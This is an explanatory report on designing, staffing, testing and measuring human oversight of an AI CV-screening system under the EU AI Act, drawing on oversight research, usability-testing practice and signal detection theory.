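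*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats oversight as a way of reducing risk and sets out four conditions an overseer must meet. Causal power is the ability to change the system's behaviour or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which people lose when they are exhausted or so bored that their minds wander. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. All four are matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

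| Condition | How a recruiter could lack it | What the employer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The team leader routinely reverses overrides to clear the backlog | An override stands unless a second person has read the CV |
| Epistemic access | The recruiter has three minutes, or has never hired for this kind of job | More time, and vacancies matched to recruiters' experience |
| Self-control | The recruiter screens for hours without a break | Short blocks of screening between other tasks |
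| Fitting intentions | A bonus depends on applications per hour | No speed target for screening |

Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. On this view, an employer can't fairly blame a recruiter for a wrong rejection if the recruiter had no time to read the CV. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that overseers in this position can become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations. In an experiment on drone oversight, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. The finding is about feelings rather than performance, but a recruiter who feels this way has little reason to read the next CV carefully.

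Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, only five of which are features of the system. The others, such as motivation, exhaustion and time pressure, concern the overseer or the workplace. Accountability can help or hinder, because people who must justify their decisions may pay more attention but may also let a doubtful output stand if every override requires a report. Sterz and colleagues drew the list from earlier research and from reasoning, and say that some of the links still need empirical study.

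One of the factors is role conflict. For example, an HR manager may have to invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. The manager can't do both if correcting unfair scores requires inviting people who look weaker on paper. Recruiters who use the screener face a similar conflict if their employer judges them by how fast they fill vacancies.

The Act covers the first three conditions reasonably well, but Sterz and colleagues find little in it that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do rather than what they want. An employer could therefore train its recruiters, give them full authority and still reward them for agreeing quickly with the screener. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists such productivity targets as a threat to oversight.

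### What the employer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The Digital Omnibus did not change this sentence, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. The article doesn't explain any of these terms. McClune (2026) complains in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody says who the overseer is or exactly how to meet the requirement.

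For the screener, competence would mean that a recruiter can judge a CV for the job in question. The employer can check this by giving each recruiter 20 CVs with agreed answers before they start, and again when they switch from screening for office jobs to screening for warehouse jobs. The check matters because errors that require an understanding of the rules are the hardest to catch, as Beck and colleagues found with labellers. Training should include wrong recommendations, since Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who see system errors in training get better at spotting them later. Support would include time, a colleague to consult and a manager who accepts that careful review is slow.

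The overseer's authority has to extend beyond single applications to suspending the whole system. Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay". A team leader who needs a director's signature to stop the screener will struggle to do that when the director is unavailable.

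Providers can make deployers' task easier by precisely describing the oversight measures they leave to them under the European Commission's *Article 14*. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, although they remain free to organise their own staff. An instruction to "allow sufficient time for review" gives them almost no guidance. If the provider specifies that a careful review takes ten minutes, deployers can still choose between part-time and full-time reviewers, but they can hardly argue that one minute is enough.

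### How many recruiters the work needs

If one recruiter spends seven hours a day only on screening, they have 420 minutes for 100 applications, or 4.2 minutes each. Careful reading takes about eight minutes, and the new screen adds roughly two more for entering a provisional view, weighing the recommendation and recording a reason. At ten minutes each, the applications take 1,000 minutes a day, so the employer needs about 2.4 full-time recruiters (1,000 ÷ 420).

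The employer currently provides 300 minutes a day, 75 from each of four recruiters. To review everything carefully, each recruiter would need 250 minutes a day, more than four hours. The figure of 2.4 is a minimum because it leaves no room for holidays or illness. If recruiters are at work on 85% of working days, the employer needs 2.8.

Without the screener, reading 100 CVs carefully would take about 800 minutes, or the work of 1.9 recruiters. An employer that carefully checks every recommendation therefore spends more time than it would without the screener. This may be worthwhile if recruiters make better decisions with the screener, but an employer that bought it to save time is unlikely to spend the extra time.

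Reserving careful review for flagged applications would take less staff time. On an average day the screener flags 17 applications, including three of the five with wrong recommendations, and reviewing these takes 170 minutes. If the other 83 applications get three minutes each, the total is 419 minutes, almost exactly one full-time recruiter's working day. Each of the four recruiters would need 105 minutes a day, half an hour more than now. The other two wrong recommendations would be among the applications that get only three minutes.

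### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Recruiters who read CVs one at a time may never notice that the screener penalises career breaks, however much time they have, because the pattern appears only across many applications. *Keeping an Eye on AI* addresses this by dividing oversight among several roles. Its framework came from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, and has 20 authors from fields including psychology, law and philosophy.

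The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the job of overseeing the task layer, the people who do that job, their tools and the way the organisation arranges their work. One person can have a role in both layers.

The framework's oversight layer includes three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, people watch individual outputs and can correct them before they cause harm. In systemic oversight, people look at many outputs together and may retrain the model, redesign the interface or reorganise the work. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties. All three follow the same loop. Overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, intervene if necessary and then monitor the effect. An overseer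 who can't solve a problem passes it to someone in another role.

For the screener, the loop might look like this:

| | Recruiter: real-time | Team leader: systemic | Compliance officer: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Each CV, with any flag | The weekly share of "invite" recommendations, and a sample of rejections | Reports from the other two, and error rates by group |
| Assess | Would a careful reader reach a different result? | Is the change too large to be chance? | Could the pattern be unlawful? |
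| Decide | Follow, override or ask a colleague | Act if the share falls below 16% or rises above 24% | Take legal advice within a week |
| Intervene | Enter the decision | Stop the screener and tell the provider | Suspend all use and inform the authority |

The framework includes a template for documenting who does what, with completed examples for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, an AI system transcribes recorded video interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager oversees individual scores, a technician monitors the system's overall performance, and a compliance officer judges whether reported problems concern fairness.

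Writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk that responsibility would be unclearly divided between two formally designated overseers. In the completed template, both the technician and the compliance officer can stop the system or send a warning to the others, and all three decide at their own discretion. If scores for one group began to fall, each could send a warning and assume that someone else would act. A fixed threshold with one named person responsible, as for the screener's team leader, makes this less likely.

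In the air traffic case, supervisors monitor the controllers' workload as well as the software's performance, and they can split a crowded sector of airspace. The employer's team leader could likewise move applications to the next day when the queue exceeds what recruiters can review. In the insulin case, the pump adjusts the dose automatically, often while the patient sleeps, and the main overseer is the patient or sometimes a parent. Clinicians review the accumulated data about every three months. In the diagnostic case, radiologists oversee the AI while using it to read head scans, and senior colleagues look for patterns across patients.

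These cases show that the template can describe very different kinds of work. But the people who designed the template filled it in themselves, and they didn't measure whether oversight improved in any organisation that used it.

### Approving each decision or supervising from outside

An applicant gets no decision if the recruiter does nothing, but decisions go out as usual if the team leader does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* calls someone in the recruiter's position (in the loop) a "gate" and someone in the team leader's position (on the loop) a "switch". The two can look almost the same on screen, but a system with a gate sends a rejection once someone approves it, while a system with a switch sends it after an hour unless someone objects.

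Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people. According to *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, the natural reading is that a person must take part in the decision. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires someone who is prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene. A well-prepared overseer in this second role may protect applicants better than a person who takes part in every decision but approves them all unread.

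The employer should plan for both. The Court of Justice of the EU held in the *SCHUFA* case that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on the score. A job applicant could make the same argument about a CV score that recruiters nearly always follow.

The distinction in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* fits the first four paragraphs of Article 14 much better than the fifth, which makes human confirmation a required step before deployers can act on certain biometric matches. The paper isn't meant to define the Act's own terms.

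The recruiters who use the screener have both roles, since they make the decisions and are also supposed to notice when the system goes wrong. They know the system well, but this makes it harder for them to keep a critical distance. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* proposes adding an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level, and showing people where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark. The employer could ask its compliance officer, who is not responsible for filling vacancies, to have someone outside the recruiting team reread the sample of rejections.

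### The two-person check for biometric identification

Article 14(5) applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list of wanted people. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. Under Recital 73 (Mishcon de Reya's copy), they may work for different organisations, and one may be the system's operator. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and these include some of the uses in which a false match does the most harm.

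How much the second person adds depends on whether the two reviewers work "separately". Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of false matches. If they work independently, both will miss the same 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer instead copies the first reviewer's answer in half of cases, the miss rate in those cases stays at 20%, and the overall rate is 12% (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4%). The interface should therefore hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided.

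Some false matches are hard for everyone, so reviewers' errors aren't independent even when the answer is hidden. Suppose that 10 in every 100 false matches are lookalikes whom nobody could tell apart using the photographs, and that each reviewer misses 10 of the other 90. Each reviewer misses 20% of the false matches, and two reviewers working separately both miss about 11%. For the lookalikes, a second photograph would help more than a third reviewer.

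The Act doesn't require a second person for CV screening, and reviewing every application twice would take 4.8 recruiters. The employer could limit the second review to flagged applications that the first recruiter rejects. If there are 14 of these a day, the second reviews would take 140 minutes a day.

### Attention and skill over time

People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours, and they missed more of its occasional double jumps after the first half-hour. *Keeping an Eye on AI* counts long periods of passive monitoring among the main obstacles to oversight. Recruiters are less passive because they decide on every application, but the errors they look for are still rare. At an error rate of 5%, a recruiter who handles 25 applications a day will see no wrong recommendations on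 about 28% of days (0.95²⁵). If the provider reduces the error rate to 1%, that rises to about 78%.

A better screener can make its overseers less attentive. When a system is usually right, people have good reason to turn to other tasks, and if nothing bad happens for a while, they may develop what Sterz and colleagues, quoting earlier work, call "learned carelessness". This is a good reason for the employer to share the screening among four recruiters, in blocks of 20 to 30 minutes between interviews, rather than create full-time screening posts.

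The content of the work matters too. Faas and colleagues based their design considerations on the SMART model, in which good work is stimulating, can be mastered, allows autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. One participant in their marking workshops concentrated on answers with full marks, where the only possible correction was to take marks away, and felt bad about it. Another from the same group tried to stop students failing because of an AI error, and had a better experience than the others. An employer could similarly present the recruiters' job as finding good applicants the screener missed. Two people's reactions are weak evidence, but this would be easy to try.

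People may also pass dull work to a machine. McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI contractors who graded AI answers lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. They were helping to train a model and weren't overseers under Article 14, but a recruiter could similarly paste a CV into a chatbot and copy its answer, and the employer wouldn't get the human check it was paying for.

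Overseers can lose skill even when they work conscientiously. *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes how using an AI system can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, because they practise less and get less feedback. It cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors performing colonoscopies in Poland. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so other changes in the clinics or their patients may explain part of the fall.

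Recruiters could stay in practice by handling two of their 25 daily applications with the recommendation hidden throughout. At eight minutes each, this takes 16 minutes a day and gives the employer 160 independent judgements a month to compare with the screener's. New recruiters need more practice than this because they have no earlier skill to preserve, so they could spend their first weeks screening without recommendations.

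### When a system acts too fast for a person to intervene

The screener holds its rejection emails until the end of the next working day, which leaves time to intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* treats intervention as possible if a person can act before an output takes effect, however long after the system produced it. Designers can therefore often make intervention possible by delaying the effect.

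Nobody can review a car's emergency braking decision in the fraction of a second available, but someone can set the braking system's sensitivity beforehand, perhaps within limits fixed by law. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* calls this anticipatory oversight. People decide in advance what the system may do, examine how it behaves in use and revise the limits. They can also review its decisions afterwards and change how it handles future cases. Neither method can protect the person affected by a particular wrong decision.

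The same problem arises with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own. *Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several models or agents interact, and points to guardrails that people put in place before deployment. For instance, an agent that arranges interviews might be allowed to propose dates but not to withdraw an invitation.

It is uncertain whether limits set in advance satisfy Article 14, because the article requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. Limits that nobody can revise would fit this requirement poorly, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* classes them as ordinary design. The provider has a stronger case if someone regularly examines the system's behaviour and can both tighten the limits and stop the system safely. If the remaining risk is unacceptable under Article 9, the provider has to narrow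 the system's intended purpose or keep it off the market.

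## Testing the system and its instructions with users

To judge how much risk remains, the provider has to test the redesigned screener and its instructions, both on data and with recruiters.

### What Article 9 requires of the tests

The European Commission's edition of Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk AI systems to find the right risk management measures. Testing must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the other requirements for high-risk systems. The provider can test at any stage of development but must do so before release. It must also define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing, so it can't choose a pass mark to fit the results.

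The tests must confirm compliance with Articles 13 and 14, so the provider needs thresholds for what people understand and do, as well as for the model's error rates. A provider could miss this because the testing paragraphs don't mention users. For the screener, one threshold might be that at least 95% of recruiters can distinguish between an application the system could not read and one it recommends rejecting.

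*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper from the European regulation think tank CERRE, proposes that the system itself should be at least as accurate as people are on average at the same task. If a conventional technical system that beats people is in common use, the AI system should be at least as accurate as that system instead. For the screener, the provider would have to decide whether to compare it with recruiters who have three minutes per application or eight. This approach also compares the system alone with people alone, although the employer will use them together.

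### What a test set leaves out

Engineers usually test the screener on CVs for which someone has already entered the job's criteria correctly, but in use, recruiters enter the criteria themselves. Suppose recruiters at a new customer mark a desirable qualification as "required" in one vacancy out of ten. If this makes 25% of the recommendations for those vacancies wrong, compared with 5% for the others, the overall error rate rises to 7% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%), or 140 wrong recommendations in 2,000 instead of 100. The screener's score on the test set stays the same because the model has not changed.

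Systems that respond to people's movements or speech depend even more on who is using them. In *Complying with the EU AI Act*, Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues (2025) adapted a model that recognises hand gestures from radar data to each of nine users, which improved its performance by at least 15% on average. A single figure for the unadapted model would therefore have been of little use to any one user. The study measured the model's performance but not whether people could operate the device, which only a usability test can show.

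### Formative tests: finding and fixing problems

Medical device regulators strongly encourage formative tests but do not require them. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL (2023), devices rarely pass the final test without at least one earlier round. The firm sells such tests, so it has an interest in the claim, but the claim is easy to believe because a team that first tests with users at the end has no time left to fix the problems they find.

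The team first decides which user groups to test separately. Two people belong in different groups if their tasks or knowledge could lead them to make different mistakes. The screener has at least two groups: recruiters, who judge applications, and team leaders, who watch the weekly chart and can stop the system.

Next, the team picks the critical tasks. For medical devices, Emergo by UL defines these as steps that could cause serious harm if someone does them wrongly or skips them. The screener's provider can take them from its risk table: entering the criteria, noticing that the system could not read a CV, overriding a recommendation, undoing a decision and stopping the system.

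Each task needs a scenario that gives the participant a reason to do it without revealing how. "Override the recommendation for applicant 7" tests only whether people can find the override button. A better scenario is "The finance team needs a payroll clerk by the first of the month. Decide whom to invite from these 12 applications." One of the 12 is a scan that the system could not read, and the moderator does not tell the participant about it.

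Scenarios for foreseeable misuse should put participants under the pressure that could lead to it and let them decide how to respond. The moderator might give a recruiter 60 applications and half an hour, then watch whether they skip the bottom of the list or type something arbitrary as their provisional view. In another scenario, a manager messages the recruiter asking them to reuse the office-job settings for a warehouse vacancy. People behave better when watched, so a session without shortcuts is weak evidence that users won't take them at work. If three of 15 participants take a shortcut while observed, the provider will find it hard to argue later that the misuse was unforeseeable.

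Participants should get the same training as real users, preferably a day or more before the session, so they have time to forget some of it. They then work through the scenarios one at a time while the moderator watches without helping. In a formative test, they may think aloud. The observer notes each use error, hesitation and near miss, such as when a recruiter opens the wrong menu and recovers.

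Interviewing users after the test helps the team find the causes of their mistakes. Suppose that two of the first five recruiters pass over a scanned CV, which the screen marks "not read". Both explain in the interview that they thought the label meant no colleague had opened the application yet, as in an email inbox. The recruiters were paying attention, so more training or a brighter colour would not have helped. The team changes the label to "The system could not read this CV" and tests it with five new recruiters, because the first five now know what it means. This time everyone understands the label, but one recruiter doesn't know what to do next, so the team adds a link to the original document and tests again.

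With two failures among five people, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 5% to 85%.

### Summative tests and the number of participants

In the summative test, participants have the final instructions and work silently, since talking changes their pace and what they pay attention to. If the provider changes the design because of a failure, it has to retest the changed part.

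The chance of seeing a problem at least once depends on the share of users it affects, p, and the number of participants, n:

chance of seeing the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each participant has a probability p of meeting a problem, the probability that none of n participants meets it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if nobody fails in a test, the true failure rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05.

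| Participants | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 10% of users | Highest failure rate still possible if nobody fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 15 | 79% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 10% |
| 59 | 99.8% | 5% |

The provider therefore needs to test 59 recruiters with no failures, or 93 with one failure, to support the threshold that 95% of recruiters recognise an unread CV. A provider that can test only 15 should set a threshold that 15 people can support, or acknowledge that the test is for finding problems and does not measure a rate.

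The formula assumes that participants are a random sample of users and that the observer notices the problem whenever it occurs. The first assumption matters most for small groups of users. If a fault affects half of the recruiters who use a screen reader and no one else, a test with fifteen other recruiters will not reveal it. A test with one screen reader user has a 50% chance of revealing it, and a test with three has an 87.5% chance.

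The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers sample sizes in an appendix to its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*. *What is an appropriate sample size?*, a chapter in a book on usability testing, reports that the agency expects at least 15 participants per distinct user group. Other regulators that follow IEC 62366 do not specify a number, but according to the chapter there is an implied need to meet the prevailing standard of care.

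The FDA's number rests on limited evidence. The appendix draws on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people tested a web-based timesheet program. Faulkner then drew random subsets of participants to see what share of the known problems each would have found. Subsets of five found 86% on average, but one found only 55%. Subsets of 15 found 97% on average and never less than 90%. These figures cover only the problems found in one program, and they would have been lower for a program with rarer problems.

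Slides from a board of the US National Academies give a practical reason for testing with so few people. Studies with the statistical power of a clinical trial would need hundreds or thousands of participants, while thoroughly questioning 45 to 90 people has "a decent chance" of revealing critical use errors. The argument depends on the questioning. If one nurse in 15 misreads a dose, the manufacturer can't tell whether the true rate is 0.2% or 30%, but it can find out why the nurse misread it and judge whether others would too.

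The AI Act does not set a number of participants, and its requirement for probabilistic thresholds does not fit well with the device approach. A sensible compromise is to set numerical thresholds where the provider can recruit enough people, and to investigate the cause of every failure on a critical task, whatever the failure rate.

### Testing with real applicants

The tests so far use old or invented applications in a simulated setting. The Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, covers only temporary tests outside a laboratory or simulation. A provider can therefore run usability tests like these without the special procedure for real-world testing, although data protection law still applies to the old applications.

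Once the screener handles live applications, the provider needs a test plan and the approval of the market surveillance authority. Under RGPD's *Article 60*, the test counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days, unless national law rules this out. The provider must register the test, sign an agreement with the employer and have qualified people oversee it. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard every recommendation. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The Digital Omnibus extended them from Annex III systems to many regulated products, and *Article 60a* now lets member states allow similar tests for the rest.

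Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* lists what they must be told first, including the test's purpose and length, how to have a recommendation reversed, and their right to refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. This consent is separate from any consent under data protection law. The Act defines a subject as any person who participates, so a careful provider would get consent from the recruiters as well as the applicants.

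Freely given consent is hard to obtain from someone who wants a job. Applicants may suspect that refusing will make them look uncooperative, despite any assurances in the consent form. The employer also needs an equally good route for those who refuse. If 30% refuse, recruiters have to read 600 applications a month without the screener. At eight minutes each, this takes 80 of the 100 hours that the four recruiters now spend on screening. Applicants who agree may also differ from those who refuse, so the results may not hold for all applicants.

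Recruiters can reverse a wrong rejection only while the vacancy is open. The provider can avoid this problem by running the screener in the background while recruiters decide without seeing its recommendations. This protects applicants and shows how the model performs on live data, but it leaves the interface untested. Recruiters could try the interface on old applications first, and use it on live ones only once they can operate it reliably.

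### What the instructions must contain

Before a live test, the employer must receive the relevant instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. The instructions need their own testing because, although a lawyer can check that they are complete, their comprehensibility depends on the reader.

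The required contents are easy to turn into questions. The answers below are for the uneven case, in which the screener makes half its errors on applicants with a career break.

| Required content | Question for the reader | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Whom can you contact about a fault? | The provider's support desk |
| Intended purpose | Can you use the screener for a warehouse vacancy? | No, only for office jobs |
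| Accuracy, its metrics and what affects it | Of 400 suitable applicants, how many will the screener recommend rejecting? | About 50 |
| Circumstances of use or misuse that may lead to risks | You have 60 applications left on Friday. Can you reject those marked "reject" unopened? | No, some of them are suitable |
| Help with explaining and interpreting the output, where applicable | Two applicants are in the same band. Which is better? | The screener can't tell |
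| Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Which applicants does the screener most often get wrong? | Those with a career break |
| Input data and relevant facts about the datasets, when appropriate | What happens to a CV that the system can't read? | It gets no recommendation, so you read it yourself |
| Changes planned at the time of the conformity assessment, if any | What may the next update change? | Only what the list of planned changes contains |
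| Oversight measures | You stop the screener at three o'clock. What happens to today's rejection emails? | The system holds them |
| Hardware, lifetime, maintenance and updates | How often must you install updates? | Every month |
| Use of the logs, where relevant | Where can you see who overrode a recommendation? | In the decision log |

Recruiters don't need every answer in the instructions, which is a good reason to give them a short guide of their own. The question about updates is for the IT department, and the one about logs is for the compliance officer.

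CERRE suggests basing the instructions on model cards, short documents in which developers describe a model's purpose, training data and test results. Model cards cover several of the points required in the instructions but usually include little about risks, misuse or performance for particular groups. CERRE proposes extending them to cover the whole system and adding concrete examples and a list of changes for each new version. It reports no tests of these proposals with readers. The Spanish supervisor AESIA has also published a guide to the transparency duties that covers the instructions.

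### Running a comprehension test

EU medicines law offers a model for testing instructions, because manufacturers have to test package leaflets on potential patients. The European Commission's 2009 guideline on readability describes a pilot, followed by tests of the leaflet on two groups of ten people. Participants are asked questions, look up the answers in the leaflet and explain them in their own words. For each question, at least 16 of the 20 participants should find the right passage and understand it.

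Testing whether users can find a passage separately from whether they understand it shows what to fix. If a recruiter can't find what happens to unsent emails, the writer needs a better heading or index. If the recruiter finds the passage but gives the wrong answer, the wording needs to change. The standard is modest, because with 16 correct answers out of 20, the true share of users who understand could be anywhere between 56% and 94%. A provider could set a higher standard for questions where a wrong answer means somebody loses an interview.

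Testers should ask what the reader would do, because people can repeat a sentence they have not understood. Testers could also put the same questions to a few recruiters who have not seen the instructions. If these recruiters do as well as those who have, the answers are too easy to guess or the instructions add nothing.

### How well readers understand accuracy figures

The screener rejects 50 of the 400 suitable applicants, or 12.5%. If the manual states that it is "95% accurate", a recruiter will probably conclude that it rejects only 5% of them, or 20. The 95% figure is correct, but it also covers the 1,600 unsuitable applicants, most of whom are easy to reject.

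Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of misunderstanding in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding of Algorithm Performance*. A confusion matrix is the standard table that compares a system's predictions with the right answers. Interviews and a survey showed that lay readers struggled with its terms and did not know which direction to read it in. The researchers also ran an experiment with 483 people, using a system that predicts reoffending. Replacing the technical terms with words from that setting improved understanding, and flow charts helped most. The screener's manual should therefore use "suitable applicants the system rejects" instead of "false negatives".

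Writing probabilities as counts, such as "50 of 400", also helps readers reason with them. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs found that people solved about 4% of problems when the figures were percentages and 24% when they were counts. People still got about three quarters of the problems wrong with counts. The problems required them to combine several figures, so the manual should do the calculation and print the result.

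Describing where a system fails can be more useful than reporting its overall accuracy. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people such descriptions while they judged reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. Across studies with 225 participants, the descriptions could make people and AI more accurate together, partly because people recognised the AI's failures. For the screener, this favours a warning such as "often wrong about applicants with a career break" over a more precise accuracy figure. But participants read the descriptions during the task, so the result supports a warning on the screen more than one in the manual.

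Users' experience of a system can also outweigh what they read in the instructions. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust in it, but that the effect depended on the accuracy they observed. Recruiters rarely learn that they rejected a suitable applicant, so their experience will make the screener look better than it is. A comprehension test on the first day can't detect the effect of that experience, so the provider should repeat some of the questions after a few months of use.

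### Small firms and cheaper methods

Three formative rounds with five recruiters each, followed by a final test with 15 recruiters and 15 team leaders, add up to 45 sessions. If each session takes half a working day to prepare, run and analyse, the total is about 23 days. Paying participants €100 each adds €4,500. This is a noticeable burden for a firm with six employees, although it can reduce it somewhat by including the comprehension questions in the same sessions.

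The Digital Omnibus text on EUR-Lex lets smaller firms scale their quality management to their size, provided they keep the rigour needed for compliance. It does not relax the testing duties in Article 9. Small firms can also test in a regulatory sandbox, but member states have until 2 August 2027 to open one, so it may become available only four months before the duties apply to the screener.

Expert inspection is the usual cheap alternative to user testing. Two or three usability specialists separately check the screens against established design principles. Jeffries, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, compared four methods on one product. Inspection by specialists cost the least and found the most problems, including more of the serious ones than user testing did, but it also produced many trivial ones.

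The results depend heavily on the inspector. *The Evaluator Effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2001) reviewed earlier studies and found that the problems reported by any two evaluators of the same system overlapped by only 5% to 65% on average. Evaluators of user tests also differed in this way, so a second observer is useful there too. Specialists are most likely to miss problems that come from the work itself, because they have no queue of applications and no manager waiting for a shortlist. They may also know too much about AI to misread "95% accurate" as users might.

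Automated checks of the instructions have a similar weakness. Readability formulas measure the lengths of words and sentences, so "The system is 95% accurate" gets an excellent score whether or not readers understand what it means. Having a language model answer all the questions in the table from the manual is a quick way to find gaps and contradictions. Correct answers show that the manual contains the information, but a recruiter in a hurry may still not find it.

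A firm with little money should first use inspection and automated checks to remove the obvious faults, then spend its money on testing with recruiters. If 40% of recruiters misread the label "not read", one round of testing with five recruiters has a 92% chance of revealing the problem. The round costs €500 and takes two and a half days of work.

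## Measuring whether oversight works

A recruiter who can easily find the override button and fully understands the instructions may still override the system on the wrong applications. The EDPS considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. To measure that effect, the provider has to count both the errors that recruiters correct and the new ones they introduce.

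### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to oversight, with the AI's errors as the signal. The paper separates sensitivity, which is how well people can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A recruiter with low sensitivity needs more time or better information, while one who is reluctant to override the AI may need only a manager's backing.

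Both measures come from the hit rate (H), which is the share of wrong recommendations that recruiters override, and the false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of correct recommendations they override.

Suppose recruiters override 60% of the screener's 100 wrong recommendations a month and 10% of its 1,900 correct ones. They correct 60 errors but introduce 190, which leaves 230 wrong decisions, compared with 100 if they had accepted every recommendation. A provider that reported only the 60% hit rate could present this as a success.

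Oversight reduces the number of errors only if the false-alarm rate (F) times the 1,900 correct recommendations is smaller than the hit rate (H) times the 100 incorrect ones. At a hit rate of 60%, the false-alarm rate has to stay below about 3.2%. Even recruiters who caught every error would add more errors than they corrected if they overrode more than 5.3% of the correct recommendations.

The theory assumes that each application gives the recruiter an impression of how likely the recommendation is to be wrong. These impressions vary. For correct recommendations they form one bell curve, and for wrong ones they form another of the same width, further along the scale. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point beyond which the recruiter overrides, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive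 c means reluctance to override. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. For the recruiters, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.53 and c is about 0.51. They tell wrong recommendations from correct ones far better than chance (a d′ of 0) and are already somewhat reluctant to override. Their overrides still introduce more errors than they fix because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

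If all wrong decisions count equally, recruiters should override only when their impression is at least 19 times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one. The table shows the effect of following this rule, and the effect of recruiters becoming more sensitive instead.

| Recruiters' behaviour | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Wrong decisions per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
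| Accept everything | 0% | 0% | – | – | 100 |
| Override as now | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 230 |
| Same sensitivity, best possible criterion | 12.5% | 0.36% | 1.53 | 1.92 | 94 |
| Higher sensitivity | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 | 78 |

Telling recruiters to override less often would remove the damage, but their oversight would save only six decisions a month, which makes it almost useless. To save many more, they have to get better at recognising errors.

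An employer might accept many unnecessary interviews to save a few good applicants, but the current overrides also lose more good applicants than they save. In the uneven case, the screener wrongly recommends rejecting 50 suitable applicants and correctly recommends inviting 350. Recruiters with the same two rates for both kinds of recommendation rescue 30 of the 50 but turn away 35 of the 350. This leaves 55 suitable applicants without an interview, five more than without oversight. If recruiters overrode only "reject" recommendations, the number would fall to 20, but there would be 155 unnecessary interviews. The provider should therefore report the rates separately for "invite" and "reject".

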